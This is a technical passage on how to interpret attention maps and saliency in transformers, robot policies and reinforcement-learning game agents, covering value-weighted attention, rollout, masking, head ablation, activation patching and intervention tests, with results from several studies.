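Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a marker at the start of the input and 0.3 on a cup, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its length gives contributions of 0.07 and 0.6. The cup therefore contributes more than eight times as much as the marker, even though the marker is more than twice as bright on the attention map.

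These value-weighted norms still don't measure direction. Two contributions of length 0.6 cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long contribution has no effect if later layers don't respond to its direction. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) found that, on a classification task, removing the six heads ranked highest by size and direction together lowered the F1 score by 0.014, compared with 0.007 for the top six by size alone.

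A token with a short value vector isn't necessarily harmless to remove. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reported that the first and last movements in a robot's plan attract extra attention, compared them to attention sinks, and used them to decide how much of the plan to execute before making a new one. Zheng and colleagues tested the comparison with sinks in π0.5, but not the rule for execution. The two tokens received 5.4% of the attention within the plan, compared with the 4% they would receive if all 50 tokens had equal shares. Their value vectors were of ordinary length, and each token contributed about 1.5 times as much as the average movement. The extra attention came from the position encodings. At the first layer, it disappeared when the researchers removed these encodings, and it moved to the middle of the plan when they gave the middle tokens the outermost positions.

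The token that did look like a sink was the start marker, which had a large attention weight and a short value vector. A value-weighted map would have shown this token as unimportant, yet setting its value to zero raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 points in one experiment and 6.0 in another. It's unclear why the change helped, and the result comes from one trained model on five simulated tasks.

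Designers can also build dedicated attention sinks into a policy. The robot policy in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) had isolated bright cells in its raw attention maps. Its developers added spare tokens and a learnable sink in every attention layer. After further training, attention in their example follows the bag of popcorn that the robot reaches for. Adding the spare tokens wasn't enough by itself, since the bright cells were unchanged early in training.

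### Following attention through several layers

Value-weighted norms correct a single layer. Attention rollout, which Kadem and Zheng credit to Abnar and Zuidema (2020), estimates how information combines across layers. In its usual form, it averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

R = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₁ + I)

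Each row of R estimates how much each original input contributes to one token. For example, suppose that in layer 1 an image patch puts 0.6 of its attention on the word "banana" and 0.4 on itself, while the word and an action token attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the action token puts 0.9 of its attention on the patch and 0.1 on the word. Rollout then estimates that the action token is 0.5 itself, 0.315 patch and 0.185 word. The word therefore accounts for 37% of what the action token took from the other two tokens, although the layer 2 map shows only 10%.

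Rollout accounts for mixing but treats every weight as a contribution, so a sink counts in full. It also assumes that half of each token survives every layer, and it leaves out the network F. Using value-weighted contributions in place of A would reduce the problem with sinks but not the other two. Like raw weights, neither method shows whether an input counted for or against an action.

### What a mask can prove

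A weight of 0.001 leaves room for doubt, but a mask makes a weight exactly zero by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Masking a token in one layer proves little, because its information may take another route. To check all the routes, an inspector can replace each layer in the rollout product with a table M that has a 1 wherever token i may read token j, and a 1 for each token's own residual connection:

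P = M_L × … × M₁

If the entry for the action token and token j is zero, no path connects them, so token j cannot affect the action at that step, whatever weights training produced. The object that token j shows may still affect the action, since a second camera or a memory may supply the same information.

The table has to cover the whole policy. In the first stage of training, *APT* (2026) masks every instruction token in its action expert and describes what remains as a pure function from vision to action. That description is right for the action expert, but it holds for the whole policy only if the image tokens haven't already attended to the instruction in the vision-language model that supplies them. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, two other robot policies, a mask prevents image tokens from attending to the instruction, which comes later in the input. The mask therefore rules out any effect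 from swapping image tokens between the apple and banana runs, and *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* found none in these policies.

Researchers can also add a mask after training. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this to π0.5 on four LIBERO suites of simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, each measured over 200 episodes.

| What the mask blocks | LIBERO-10 (two-part tasks) | Goal | Spatial | Object |
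|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Action tokens reading images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Action tokens reading text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Images and text reading each other | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Both of the previous two | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

Action tokens don't need to attend directly to the text on three of the four suites. The instruction can still reach them through the image tokens, so this result doesn't show that the instruction is unimportant there. Success on the Goal suite drops to 10.5% when both routes are blocked. The tasks in that suite share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to tell them apart.

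In the LIBERO-10 column, blocking one route reduced success to zero, but blocking a second route as well left it at 71.5%. The robot therefore can't have failed under the first mask because it needed the instruction. More likely, that mask produced text tokens unlike any in the action expert's training, and the robot did better when the second mask blocked access to them. Success after masking a route shows that the policy can manage without it, but failure doesn't establish that the policy needs the route, because the mask itself may have disrupted the policy.

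The effect of a mask also depends on which tokens it covers. Blocking all the text lowered π0.5's performance by an average of 13.8 points across the four suites, but Shi and colleagues report a drop of only 1.3 points from blocking the instruction's own tokens. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from blocking the start marker and a newline token.

### Removing a head

Where a path is open, an experiment is needed to establish whether the policy uses it. The simplest experiment is to set one head's output to zero and measure the change in the action or the reward. But a head may never output zero in normal use, so later layers may fail only because that input is unusual. Kadem and Zheng describe a milder version, which substitutes the head's average output over many inputs. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because an average can also be unusual for a particular frame.

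If removing a head changes nothing, the policy may still have been using it. A second head may also supply the ball's position, so that the policy needs only one of them to move the paddle. Or the second may be a backup head, which becomes active only when the first is gone. An inspector can distinguish these cases by recording the second head's output with and without the first, to see whether it contributes in both runs or only after the removal. In either case, removing both heads should make the paddle miss.

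*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to limit how much later heads compensate when a head is removed. The procedure runs the model once and records all the attention weights, then removes the head and runs the model again with those weights fixed. Later heads can still receive different values, but they can't redirect their attention. In that study, removing heads with and without fixing the weights gave similar results.

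Even heads with exactly the expected attention pattern may account for little of an ability. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined induction heads in language models, which attend to whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. Removing the five clearest examples from each model eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit it got from seeing text repeated.

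### Replacing an output with one from another input

Activation patching replaces the output of one component, such as a head, with that component's output from a different run. If two frames differ only in which side the ball is on, an inspector can copy a head's output from the run with the ball on the right into the run with the ball on the left. As with a change to the agent's memory, a paddle that then moves right is better evidence that the head carries the ball's side than a paddle that merely misses. Patching also avoids replacing outputs with zeros or averages, although the combination of one run's output with another's context may still be unlike those in training.

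*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* measures the result as a fraction of the way from the original path to the path the robot takes when the instruction names the other object:

E = (patched − original) · (reference − original) / ‖reference − original‖²

If the arm ends 10 cm to the left in the original run, 10 cm to the right in the reference run and 4 cm to the right in the patched run, then E = 14/20 = 0.7.

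The study patched the connections through which each layer of the vision-language model supplies the action expert. In MolmoBot, patching one of the 36 connections gave an E above 0.5, and patching three adjacent ones gave nearly 0.7. To find out what passes through them, the researchers also patched from runs in which the robot had to pick up a different object at the same location. The resulting shift never exceeded 0.022. So these connections appear to pass on where to reach, after the model has already settled which object to pick up.

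The researchers then trained policies with only the connections they had identified. MolmoBot succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 episodes with three of the 36 connections and 46.9% with all of them. When they adapted the trained policy to use a single connection, its success rate was 44.5% with one from the identified group and 17.8% with one from outside it. These results are unusually thorough support for a claim about use, but they provide little evidence about tracking, because every patch was applied at the first moment of an episode, when both objects were in view.

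Patching takes many runs, and this study needed more than 775,000. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) instead estimates the effects from gradients. It multiplies the change in each internal number by how sensitive the output is to that number. The estimate can fail when the change is large, so an inspector should confirm the important cases by patching.

### Gating all the heads together

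Removing heads one at a time can't reveal how they work in combination. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate G between 0 and 1 and fit all the gates at once, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The loss is

−Σ log P(correct output | G) − λ Σ log(G / (1 − G))

with limits on the last term so that it can't dominate. They first fit the gates with λ = 0, then fit them twice more from that starting point. A positive λ pushes gates toward 1 and gives G⁺, and a negative λ pushes them toward 0 and gives G⁻. A head that doesn't affect the task follows the push both times. The table shows three invented heads.

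| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating: G⁻ | Interfering: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevant: G⁺(1 − G⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

Nam and colleagues applied this method to four Llama 3 language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. About 53% of heads helped with mathematics, while 63% were irrelevant to questions about syntax. To check the labels, they switched heads off in order of score, and performance fell, stayed level or rose as expected.

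The labels were much less stable for individual heads. On the syntax questions, 68.5% of the heads in the largest model counted as facilitating in at least one of ten fits, but only 1.4% did in all ten. Different fits found different sets of heads, each enough for the task. A statement like "this head follows the ball" may therefore depend on which other heads are active.

For an agent, an inspector could fit the gates to the actions the policy chose in recorded episodes, then run the gated policy to check that it still earns reward. The gates would show which heads matter but not what they compute, so the inspector would still need patching to find out whether a head carries the ball's position.

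### Attention and distance between cars

Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, trained a policy to drive a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The policy is much smaller than a robot transformer, with one attention layer and two heads. It receives five numbers for its own car and five for each of six neighbours, one for whether the vehicle is present, two for position and two for velocity. In the ten seconds before a lane change, the attention weight on the leading car in the target lane was higher when that car was closer. In one example of a move to the left, this weight peaked during the lane change, while the weight on the car directly ahead fell.

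Wan and colleagues consider the link between attention and distance reasonable, since a closer car is more dangerous. This makes the attention map plausible, but their attention-based policies generally came within a second of a collision more often than a policy without attention. The weight on the car ahead may also have fallen partly because the weights sum to one and another weight had risen.

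They then applied a causal-discovery algorithm and concluded that the car's action depends causally on vehicles in the target lane. But the algorithm inferred its graph only from correlations among attention weights. They didn't move a vehicle or alter the network to test whether the steering changed.

That test would be easy with only 35 input numbers. An inspector could take a recorded frame, move the left leader 20 metres further away, leave everything else unchanged and compare the steering and throttle before and after. They could then repeat the change with the attention weights frozen. If the steering responds just as strongly, the distance acts through the car's value vector, and the correlation between weight and distance doesn't explain the response. Patching each head's output from the altered frame into the original would show which head passes the distance on. Moving a car in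 an unrelated lane by the same amount would serve as a control. Continuing the simulation would show whether the difference affects the lane change.

None of this could establish tracking, because the policy has no memory and receives every vehicle's position afresh at each step.

### Do robot attention maps predict what matters?

Shi and colleagues both measured and masked attention, so the measurements can be compared directly with the effects of masking. They recorded attention in π0.5 and another robot policy, OpenVLA, on LIBERO-10, using the simulator to label the pixels of the robot and the relevant objects. The patch that received the most attention lay on the robot or an object 96% of the time for OpenVLA, compared with 63% for π0.5. Someone comparing the attention maps would probably expect OpenVLA to depend more on visual input.

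The masking results suggest that OpenVLA relied less than π0.5 on reading the images directly, even though its brightest patches were in more sensible places. When action tokens couldn't read the images, π0.5's average success over the four suites fell from 97% to 1%, while OpenVLA's fell from 71% to 23%. OpenVLA's text tokens come after the images and can absorb visual information, so its action tokens can still get that information through the text.

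Other interventions did confirm that the objects matter. Painting over the target object with background lowered π0.5's success by an average of 76 points. The same change lowered OpenVLA's success by 48 points, and painting over the whole robot lowered it by 69. An attention map restricted to the target would not have shown that OpenVLA depends more on seeing the robot than on seeing the target.

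Shi and colleagues also found that attention shifts as a task proceeds, for example from a stove to the moka pot that belongs on it, and they describe the policies as tracking the relevant objects over time. These shifts don't establish tracking as defined here, because a policy could find the pot again in every new image.

Interventions sometimes support a guess based on attention maps. *VLA Knows Its Limits* inferred from its maps that attention to the language tokens was largely redundant, because the image tokens already contained most of the instruction's meaning. The token swaps in π0.5 later showed that image tokens carry the instruction. The loss of only 1.3 points without direct access to the instruction is also consistent with this.

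Many robot papers present attention heat maps without testing whether the highlighted regions affect the policy's actions. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) explicitly calls its heat maps a qualitative diagnostic, not a causal attribution. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, note that attention in current robot policies often falls on the background. They propose scoring image regions by how much blurring them changes the action, and they report that the share of high-scoring regions in the background predicts how well a policy copes with new conditions.

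### Language-model agents

A language-model agent works by writing text, including commands to outside tools, and reading the results. *Thought Anchors* (2025) provides relevant evidence from a model that reasons through mathematics problems in writing but doesn't use tools. The study identified "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and tested the effect of removing them. With all its heads, the model answered 64% of problems correctly. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 28%, while removing 512 other heads lowered it to 37%.

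The attention pattern therefore identified heads that matter more than others. But about three quarters of the loss also occurred with the control heads, so without that comparison the receiver heads would have looked far more important than they were. The result concerns hundreds of heads at once and doesn't show that any particular sentence with a bright attention map affected the answer.

Unlike a recurrent game player, a transformer agent can look up a tool's result in the keys and values stored for its tokens, as long as the result stays in the agent's input. Information about a file the agent read an hour ago remains there whether or not any head attends to it, so finding it there is little evidence that the agent is tracking the file. An inspector can test this better by replacing the stored keys and values with those from a run in which the file had different contents, and checking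 whether the agent's next command changes. Tokens the agent has written since may also carry the file's contents, so an unchanged command is convincing evidence against tracking only if the inspector replaced their keys and values too.

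## Turning attention maps into measurements

Someone who watches a Breakout agent's saliency map will see the ball light up many times, but may not notice how often the bricks do. Counting helps, provided the inspector decides what to count before looking at the maps. The inspector fixes a list of objects, labels a set of frames, adds up the saliency inside each object, and compares the totals with a baseline.

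An inspector also has to choose which signal to measure. Many game-playing networks have no attention weights, so the inspector must compute a saliency map, and different saliency methods can produce different maps for the same network.

### Three saliency methods and one neuron

Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Perturbation methods blur or remove part of the image and measure how far the output moves. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the value of the output and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it:

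Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the later layer, and qᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, usually its activation times the connecting weight. A common version counts only positive contributions.

These methods can give different results for a single neuron. Suppose its output is max(0, 3b − 2w), where b is the brightness of a ball and w is the brightness of a wall. If both are 1, the output is 1.

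| Method | Result for ball and wall | Ball's share | Wall's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slopes of 3 and −2 | 60% | 40% |
| Perturbation (set to zero) | output changes by 1 and 2 | 33% | 67% |
| LRP, positive contributions only | contributions of 3 and 0 | 100% | 0% |

The output is more sensitive to a small change in the ball, but removing the wall changes it more, because the output can't fall below zero when the ball is removed. This version of LRP assigns the wall zero relevance because the wall only lowers the output. All of these results are correct, but an inspector who used only this version of LRP would conclude that the neuron ignores the wall.

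When saliency is measured by blurring, a plain patch of background has zero saliency in any network, trained or not, because blurring doesn't change it. A blur centred just beside a ball also smears the ball, so some of the ball's saliency ends up on the background around it. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over several copies of the image with random noise added.

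Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to produce a mask that dims as much of the image as possible while leaving the policy's action almost unchanged. To compare their method with older ones, they trained new policies that could see only the pixels each method had marked as important. The table gives these policies' average returns.

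| Game | Learned mask | Perturbation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The learned masks clearly keep more of what a policy needs to play. That doesn't establish what the original policy used, since a new policy may use anything in the pixels it gets. In a simulated driving task, the original policy earned more reward with the masked images than with the full ones on nine of ten maps. The mask had presumably removed something that was hurting the policy's performance, and an inspector would want to identify it.

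Masks of this kind can also miss black objects. Multiplying a black pixel by any mask value leaves it black, so the mask can leave the object out without changing the masked image. Shi, Huang and colleagues had to lighten the black features in the game Tennis for their method to work.

### An object-level profile

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds saliency up by object. Its "h-profile" uses LRP twice, once to find which neurons in the last hidden layer matter to the output, and again to find which pixels matter to each of those neurons. The score of an object o is

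h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · rₖ(o, x)

where N is the number of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k to the output on frame x, and rₖ(o, x) is the relevance to neuron k of all the object's pixels added together. The sum covers only the top neurons that together hold 90% of the relevance.

The table works through one frame with two such neurons and invented numbers.

| Object | Neuron 1 (relevance 0.6) | Neuron 2 (relevance 0.3) | h | Share among listed objects |
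|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 42% |
| Paddle | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 31% |
| Bricks | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 27% |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | not listed |

The study averages such scores over 50 labelled frames from the play of both trained and untrained agents. For the Atari games, it gets the positions of moving objects from the console's memory, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. It uses the same frames for every agent at every stage of training, so any change in a profile must come from the network's weights.

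Each training curve also starts with an untrained network, the baseline an inspector most needs. If a trained agent puts 40% of its relevance on the score display and a network with random weights does too, that 40% is not evidence of learning. In Breakout, the agents' attention shifted from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle early in training, before their scores improved noticeably. A map of the finished agent alone would not have shown which parts of its attention profile it had learned.

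Summing relevance over each object's pixels favours large objects. Suppose the ball covers 4 pixels, the paddle 20 and the bricks 600, and they receive 20%, 20% and 60% of an agent's relevance. The bricks have the highest total, but the ball gets fifty times as much relevance per pixel. If relevance were spread evenly over the three objects' pixels, the bricks would get 96%, so 60% is low for their size.

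*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, divided each object's total relevance by the number of its pixels with any relevance. *Attention Trajectories* uses the plain sum and compares agents with each other. This is reasonable because an object's size is the same for two agents that see the same frames. But a figure like "60% of attention is on the bricks" then means little without another agent's figure to compare it with.

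Robot policies that divide an image into patches need one more step, because a patch may contain several objects. *OGAM* (2026) gives each object a part of the patch's attention in proportion to how much of the patch it covers:

share of object o = Σₚ aₚcₚₒ

where aₚ is the attention on patch p and cₚₒ is the fraction of that patch covered by the object. If a patch has 0.4 of the attention and a cup covers a quarter of it, the patch adds 0.1 to the cup's share. *OGAM* then groups the shares into objects named in the instruction, the strongest competitor, everything else, and the gripper. This makes it possible to compare tasks that involve different objects, and to follow the shares over the course of an episode.

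An average over an episode can hide such changes. In *SegDAC* (2025), a robot system that divides each image into segments, attention often started on the arm and the object to be moved, then shifted to the goal once the robot had grasped the object. In one task, where the robot had to put an apple in a bowl, the apple received about 50% of the attention averaged over time. These figures come from the critic, which estimates future reward, so the apple, like the score display in Mott and colleagues' agent, might matter more to that estimate than to the robot's movement.

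### Four algorithms and a wall of bricks

The Atari part of *Attention Trajectories* compared four learning algorithms, with ten agents per algorithm in each of four games. A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods that learn from recent play. DQN and QR-DQN learn to predict the future reward of each action and train on past experience kept in a replay buffer. All agents had the same network architecture apart from the output layer.

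In Breakout, the four algorithms had similar profiles early in training and then diverged. DQN and QR-DQN returned to the bricks and ended up giving them about 60% of the total, while A2C and PPO gave them about 20%. DQN levelled off at a score of about 200, but the other three reached about 400, so QR-DQN and PPO scored about the same with very different profiles.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

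Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, an almost complete failure, but stayed near zero for A2C and PPO. Altering a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. The profile had therefore revealed a weakness that was not visible in the scores, which is the best argument for measuring attention this way. It is still unclear how DQN uses the bricks. It might aim at particular ones, or the new colour might have disrupted its network in a way unrelated to aiming.

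A replay buffer lets an agent train many times on rare events, and the researchers suspected that this drew attention to the bricks. They trained DQN and QR-DQN with buffers that held between 100 and 1,000,000 past steps. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, at a similar score. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each result averages only three agents.

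Profiles differed by algorithm in all four games. The study measured the separation with ANOSIM, a test based on ranked distances between profiles, which gives 0 when groups are not separated and 1 when they are completely separated. The values were 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pacman. The reported p-value of 0.01 is the lowest possible with 99 random shuffles. Gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation also showed the differences between algorithms and the emphasis on bricks in DQN and QR-DQN, which is a meaningful check because these methods can easily disagree.

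### Pong with a second ball

Atari games offer little control over what is worth attending to, so the same group built three versions of Pong:

- ordinary Pong, with one ball, where the agent gains a point for scoring and loses one for missing;
- distractor Pong, with a second ball that bounces in the same way but never affects the reward;
- dual Pong, where the second ball passes through the opponent's paddle, and the agent gains a point each time it hits that ball and loses one each time it misses.

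Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents on each version. The distractor agents attended mainly to the rewarded ball but still attended to the other one. The dual agents slightly preferred the second ball.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers set up 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same time, but too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents tended to hit the ball they attended to more. The distractor agents sometimes hit the worthless ball, which is consistent with their remaining attention to it. *Attention Trajectories* reports the same pattern in a test of 20 agents per version. It also reports an ANOSIM value of 0.97 for the difference between distractor and dual profiles.

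The paper describes the distractor agents as misallocating attention. They may also have had trouble telling the balls apart, so an agent that hits the worthless ball may have mistaken it for the rewarded one. One ball is off-white and the other is yellow, but the agents see the game in greyscale, and the standard conversion gives the balls brightness values of about 236 and 226 out of 255. The balls also bounce alike in the distractor version. The opponent's paddle is probably a better clue to which ball is rewarded, since the program always moves it to that ball's height. Agents trained with the colours swapped had similar profiles, which rules out a plain preference for the brighter ball but not confusion between the two.

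The evidence linking attention to choice also comes partly from comparing different versions of the game. Agents rewarded for hitting the second ball both attend to it and hit it, so the two measures would be correlated across versions even if neither affected the other. The evidence would be stronger if, among agents trained on the same version, those that attended more to the second ball also hit it more often.

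Beylier and colleagues also followed up the odd finding that Dual agents attended to the displayed scores more than the others did. They repeated the ball-choice test for 50 Dual agents with all 861 combinations of displayed scores. The scores influenced which ball the agents hit, but the effect differed between agents. One group mostly chose the first ball until their own score came close to 40, in a game that ends at 41, then tended to choose the second. In another group, the choice depended on whether the opponent had more or fewer than 10 points. The average profile shows only that these agents attend to the scores. The researchers also standardised each agent's results before grouping them, so the groups show the pattern of the preferences but not how strong they were.

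The 2024 paper also measures how often a single neuron attends to several objects at once. An object counts if its average relevance is more than 25% of the highest in that frame. Common combinations were a ball with the agent's paddle and a ball with the opponent's. A neuron that computes the distance between ball and paddle would have to attend to both, so this measure comes closer to what a player needs to know than separate totals do. But a neuron can respond to both objects without computing the distance. The result also depends on the threshold, since one near zero would count every object with a trace of relevance and one near 100% would count only the most relevant.

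### A simulated arm with eyes and joints

The last of the three studies in *Attention Trajectories* uses PPO to train an agent that controls a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agent receives images and proprioception (information about the position and movement of its joints). The main "objects" in the profile are these two channels rather than parts of a picture.

In one task, the arm uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Attention to proprioception rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and attention to vision rose later, as the reward came to depend on getting the car into its space. In the other task, the arm has to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display. The share of attention on vision also rose during training in this task, but the share on proprioception remained larger.

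The researchers suggest that the agent hardly needs to see the buttons because they never move, so it can read the display and reach for where it remembers the buttons to be. To test this, they trained ten agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random and ten with fixed buttons. After 50 million steps, the agents with moving buttons attended significantly more to the buttons (p = 0.009), and the gradient method also showed an increase.

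However, agents with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average, while those with moving buttons scored −4.5 and had learned far less. Attention changes a lot during training, so some of the difference in attention may come from comparing skilled agents with unskilled ones. Moving a button in front of an agent trained on fixed ones would test the explanation more directly. If the agent still presses where the button used to be, it wasn't using the sight of the button to aim.

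### Comparing agents with human players

Human gaze is another baseline. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares PPO agents with expert players on six Atari games. The players' eye movements came from a dataset recorded while the games advanced almost frame by frame, which gave players time to look properly. Since agents get into situations that experts avoid, the researchers trained a network to predict where a person would look on any frame. The "human" map in these comparisons is therefore an estimate, and the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze on unseen frames.

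For the agents, they used blurring. They then compared the agent's map P with the human map Q in two ways. The correlation coefficient (CC) penalises the agent equally for missing a region people look at and for attending to one they ignore. The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ Q log(Q / P)

with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. If all the human attention is on the ball and the agent puts half of its own there, KL is log 2, or 0.69, wherever the other half goes. If the agent puts none on the ball, KL is about 36. Guo and colleagues wanted such a measure because people can keep an object in mind without looking at it, so attention outside the human gaze need not be an error.

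Training made the agents' maps more like the human ones, raising the average CC from 0.170 for untrained networks to 0.320 for trained ones. Over the course of training, CC rose and fell with the game score (a correlation of 0.813). Similarity to a map of motion correlated less strongly with the score (0.404), and similarity to a map of colour, contrast and edges had a slight negative correlation with it (−0.258). Reward therefore seems to draw attention toward things that matter in the game, not just things that stand out on the screen.

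The correlation of 0.320 doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. An untrained network scores more than half as high, probably in part because blurring has no effect on the plain background that people also ignore. By the squared correlation, the two maps share about 10% of their variation after training and 3% before. Also, two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one depends on the other.

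An agent's attention can also differ from a person's for good reasons. Guo and colleagues trained agents with different discount factors and found that their attention maps were most human-like at γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9999, the Breakout agent attended mainly to the number of lives left, which affects reward only in the long run. People rarely look at that number, because they remember it.

The researchers hoped human gaze could help diagnose failures, so they collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's attention was less human-like on these frames than on ordinary ones, which they interpret as a failure of perception. In one example, the agent missed an enemy that a person would have looked at. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agent's attention was more human-like on the frames before a lost life, which they interpret as good perception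 followed by a bad decision.

The second interpretation is weaker. When a ghost is about to catch the player, the two are close together and almost any sensible map will be bright there, so similarity may rise because the frame has become simpler. Similarity also rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man on late-game frames that the agents had never reached, though it fell on such frames in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite. Guo and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from a larger number of dangerous moments, but say that this needs controlled experiments.

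Even a perfect match between an agent's attention map and human gaze would not show how the agent uses what it attends to. A person who glances at the bricks in Breakout will keep playing if the bricks change colour, whereas the DQN agents' performance collapsed. Resembling human gaze therefore makes a map more plausible but does not show that it is faithful.

### What the labels leave out

These measurements depend on object labels, which introduce errors of their own. The h-profile uses only frames in which every listed object is present and none overlap. In Breakout, this may exclude the moments when the ball touches a brick or the paddle. In a game where the ball can roll behind a wall, it would exclude every frame in which the ball is hidden, so the profile could not show what the agent attends to at those times.

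Overlap also affects saliency even when the labels are clean. If a ball is just above the paddle, a blur centred on one will reach the other, and the profile will include some of the ball's influence in the paddle's score. An inspector can check for this by repeating the measurement with a smaller blur, or only on frames where the objects are far apart.

A profile leaves out any signal that falls outside the listed objects. When *Attention Trajectories* added the background to its Pong profiles, gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation all put more than 60% of the signal there. LRP put more on the objects, and the paper takes this as support for choosing it, but a method that highlights objects is not necessarily more accurate. Some of the background signal is probably spillover from blurring near objects, and some may come from noise. It could also include something the policy uses, such as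 the empty space the ball is heading into. A profile should therefore include a row for everything else. If that row is large, the percentages for the named objects describe only a small part of what affects the agent.

Shi, Huang and colleagues labelled the right edge line and the dashed centre line as the true features in their driving task and treated the rest as background. They chose these lines because a human driver would use them and the reward depends on staying in the lane. They then made masks of different strictness for the same policy and measured how well it drove with each. For each mask, they also calculated the share of the labelled lines it kept and the share of background it removed. The first share explained 27% to 55% of the variation in return, depending on the map, and the second explained less than 9%. The product of the two explained 50% to 76%.

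So the labels capture much of what the policy needs. Scoring against them would still penalize a policy that steered well by following the edge of the grass. On one unfamiliar corner beside a lake, the mask drifted from the edge line to the grass and water, and the car got stuck. This fits the policy having stopped tracking the line, but the corner was also new to the mask network, so the drift may have been that network's error.

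Percentages also hide absolute changes. Suppose that blurring the ball changes an agent's output by 2 units, and blurring the bricks also changes it by 2. Later in training, the figures are 2 and 8. The ball's share has fallen from 50% to 20%, and a graph would show attention moving away from the ball, although the agent responds to the ball as much as before. With only two categories, as in the comparison of vision and proprioception, a rise in one share always appears as a fall in the other. Plotting the raw changes beside the shares would show which category's effect had changed. However, if all of a network's outputs have grown larger, the raw changes will be larger everywhere too. For a policy, measuring the change in action probabilities avoids this problem, because they always sum to one.

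## Testing a claim about attention by intervention

In Breakout, attention profiles suggested that DQN agents depended on the bricks, but it took a change in the bricks' colour to confirm it. An inspector can test any claim about attention in this way:

1. write the claim so that a result could contradict it;
2. predict how attention and action should change if the claim is true, and by how much;
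3. make the change in the game itself, not just in the picture, wherever possible;
4. run controls, including a change that should have no effect;
5. measure both attention and action.

### Claims that can fail

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend writing claims in this form:

*X is salient, so the agent has learned R, resulting in behaviour B.*

X is something visible in the game, R is what the network has learned about it, and B is what the agent does over a stretch of play. For example, many people believe that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, partly because saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. In the recommended form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in paddle movements that send the ball toward it. If this is true,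 moving the tunnel should move the saliency and the agent's aim with it.

This form also exposes untestable claims. One paper on a Seaquest agent contains the claim that a diver "is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". It is unclear what result would show that the agent had not misunderstood the diver. A testable version might be that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies in the same position.

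Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them, all based on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took a bright region to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence. In one case, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, so they ran it several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. In the other two, researchers changed the scene. A Ms. Pac-Man agent ignored an extra pellet they placed right beside its usual path, and a Space Invaders agent kept shooting from the left after they turned the enemy formation upside down.

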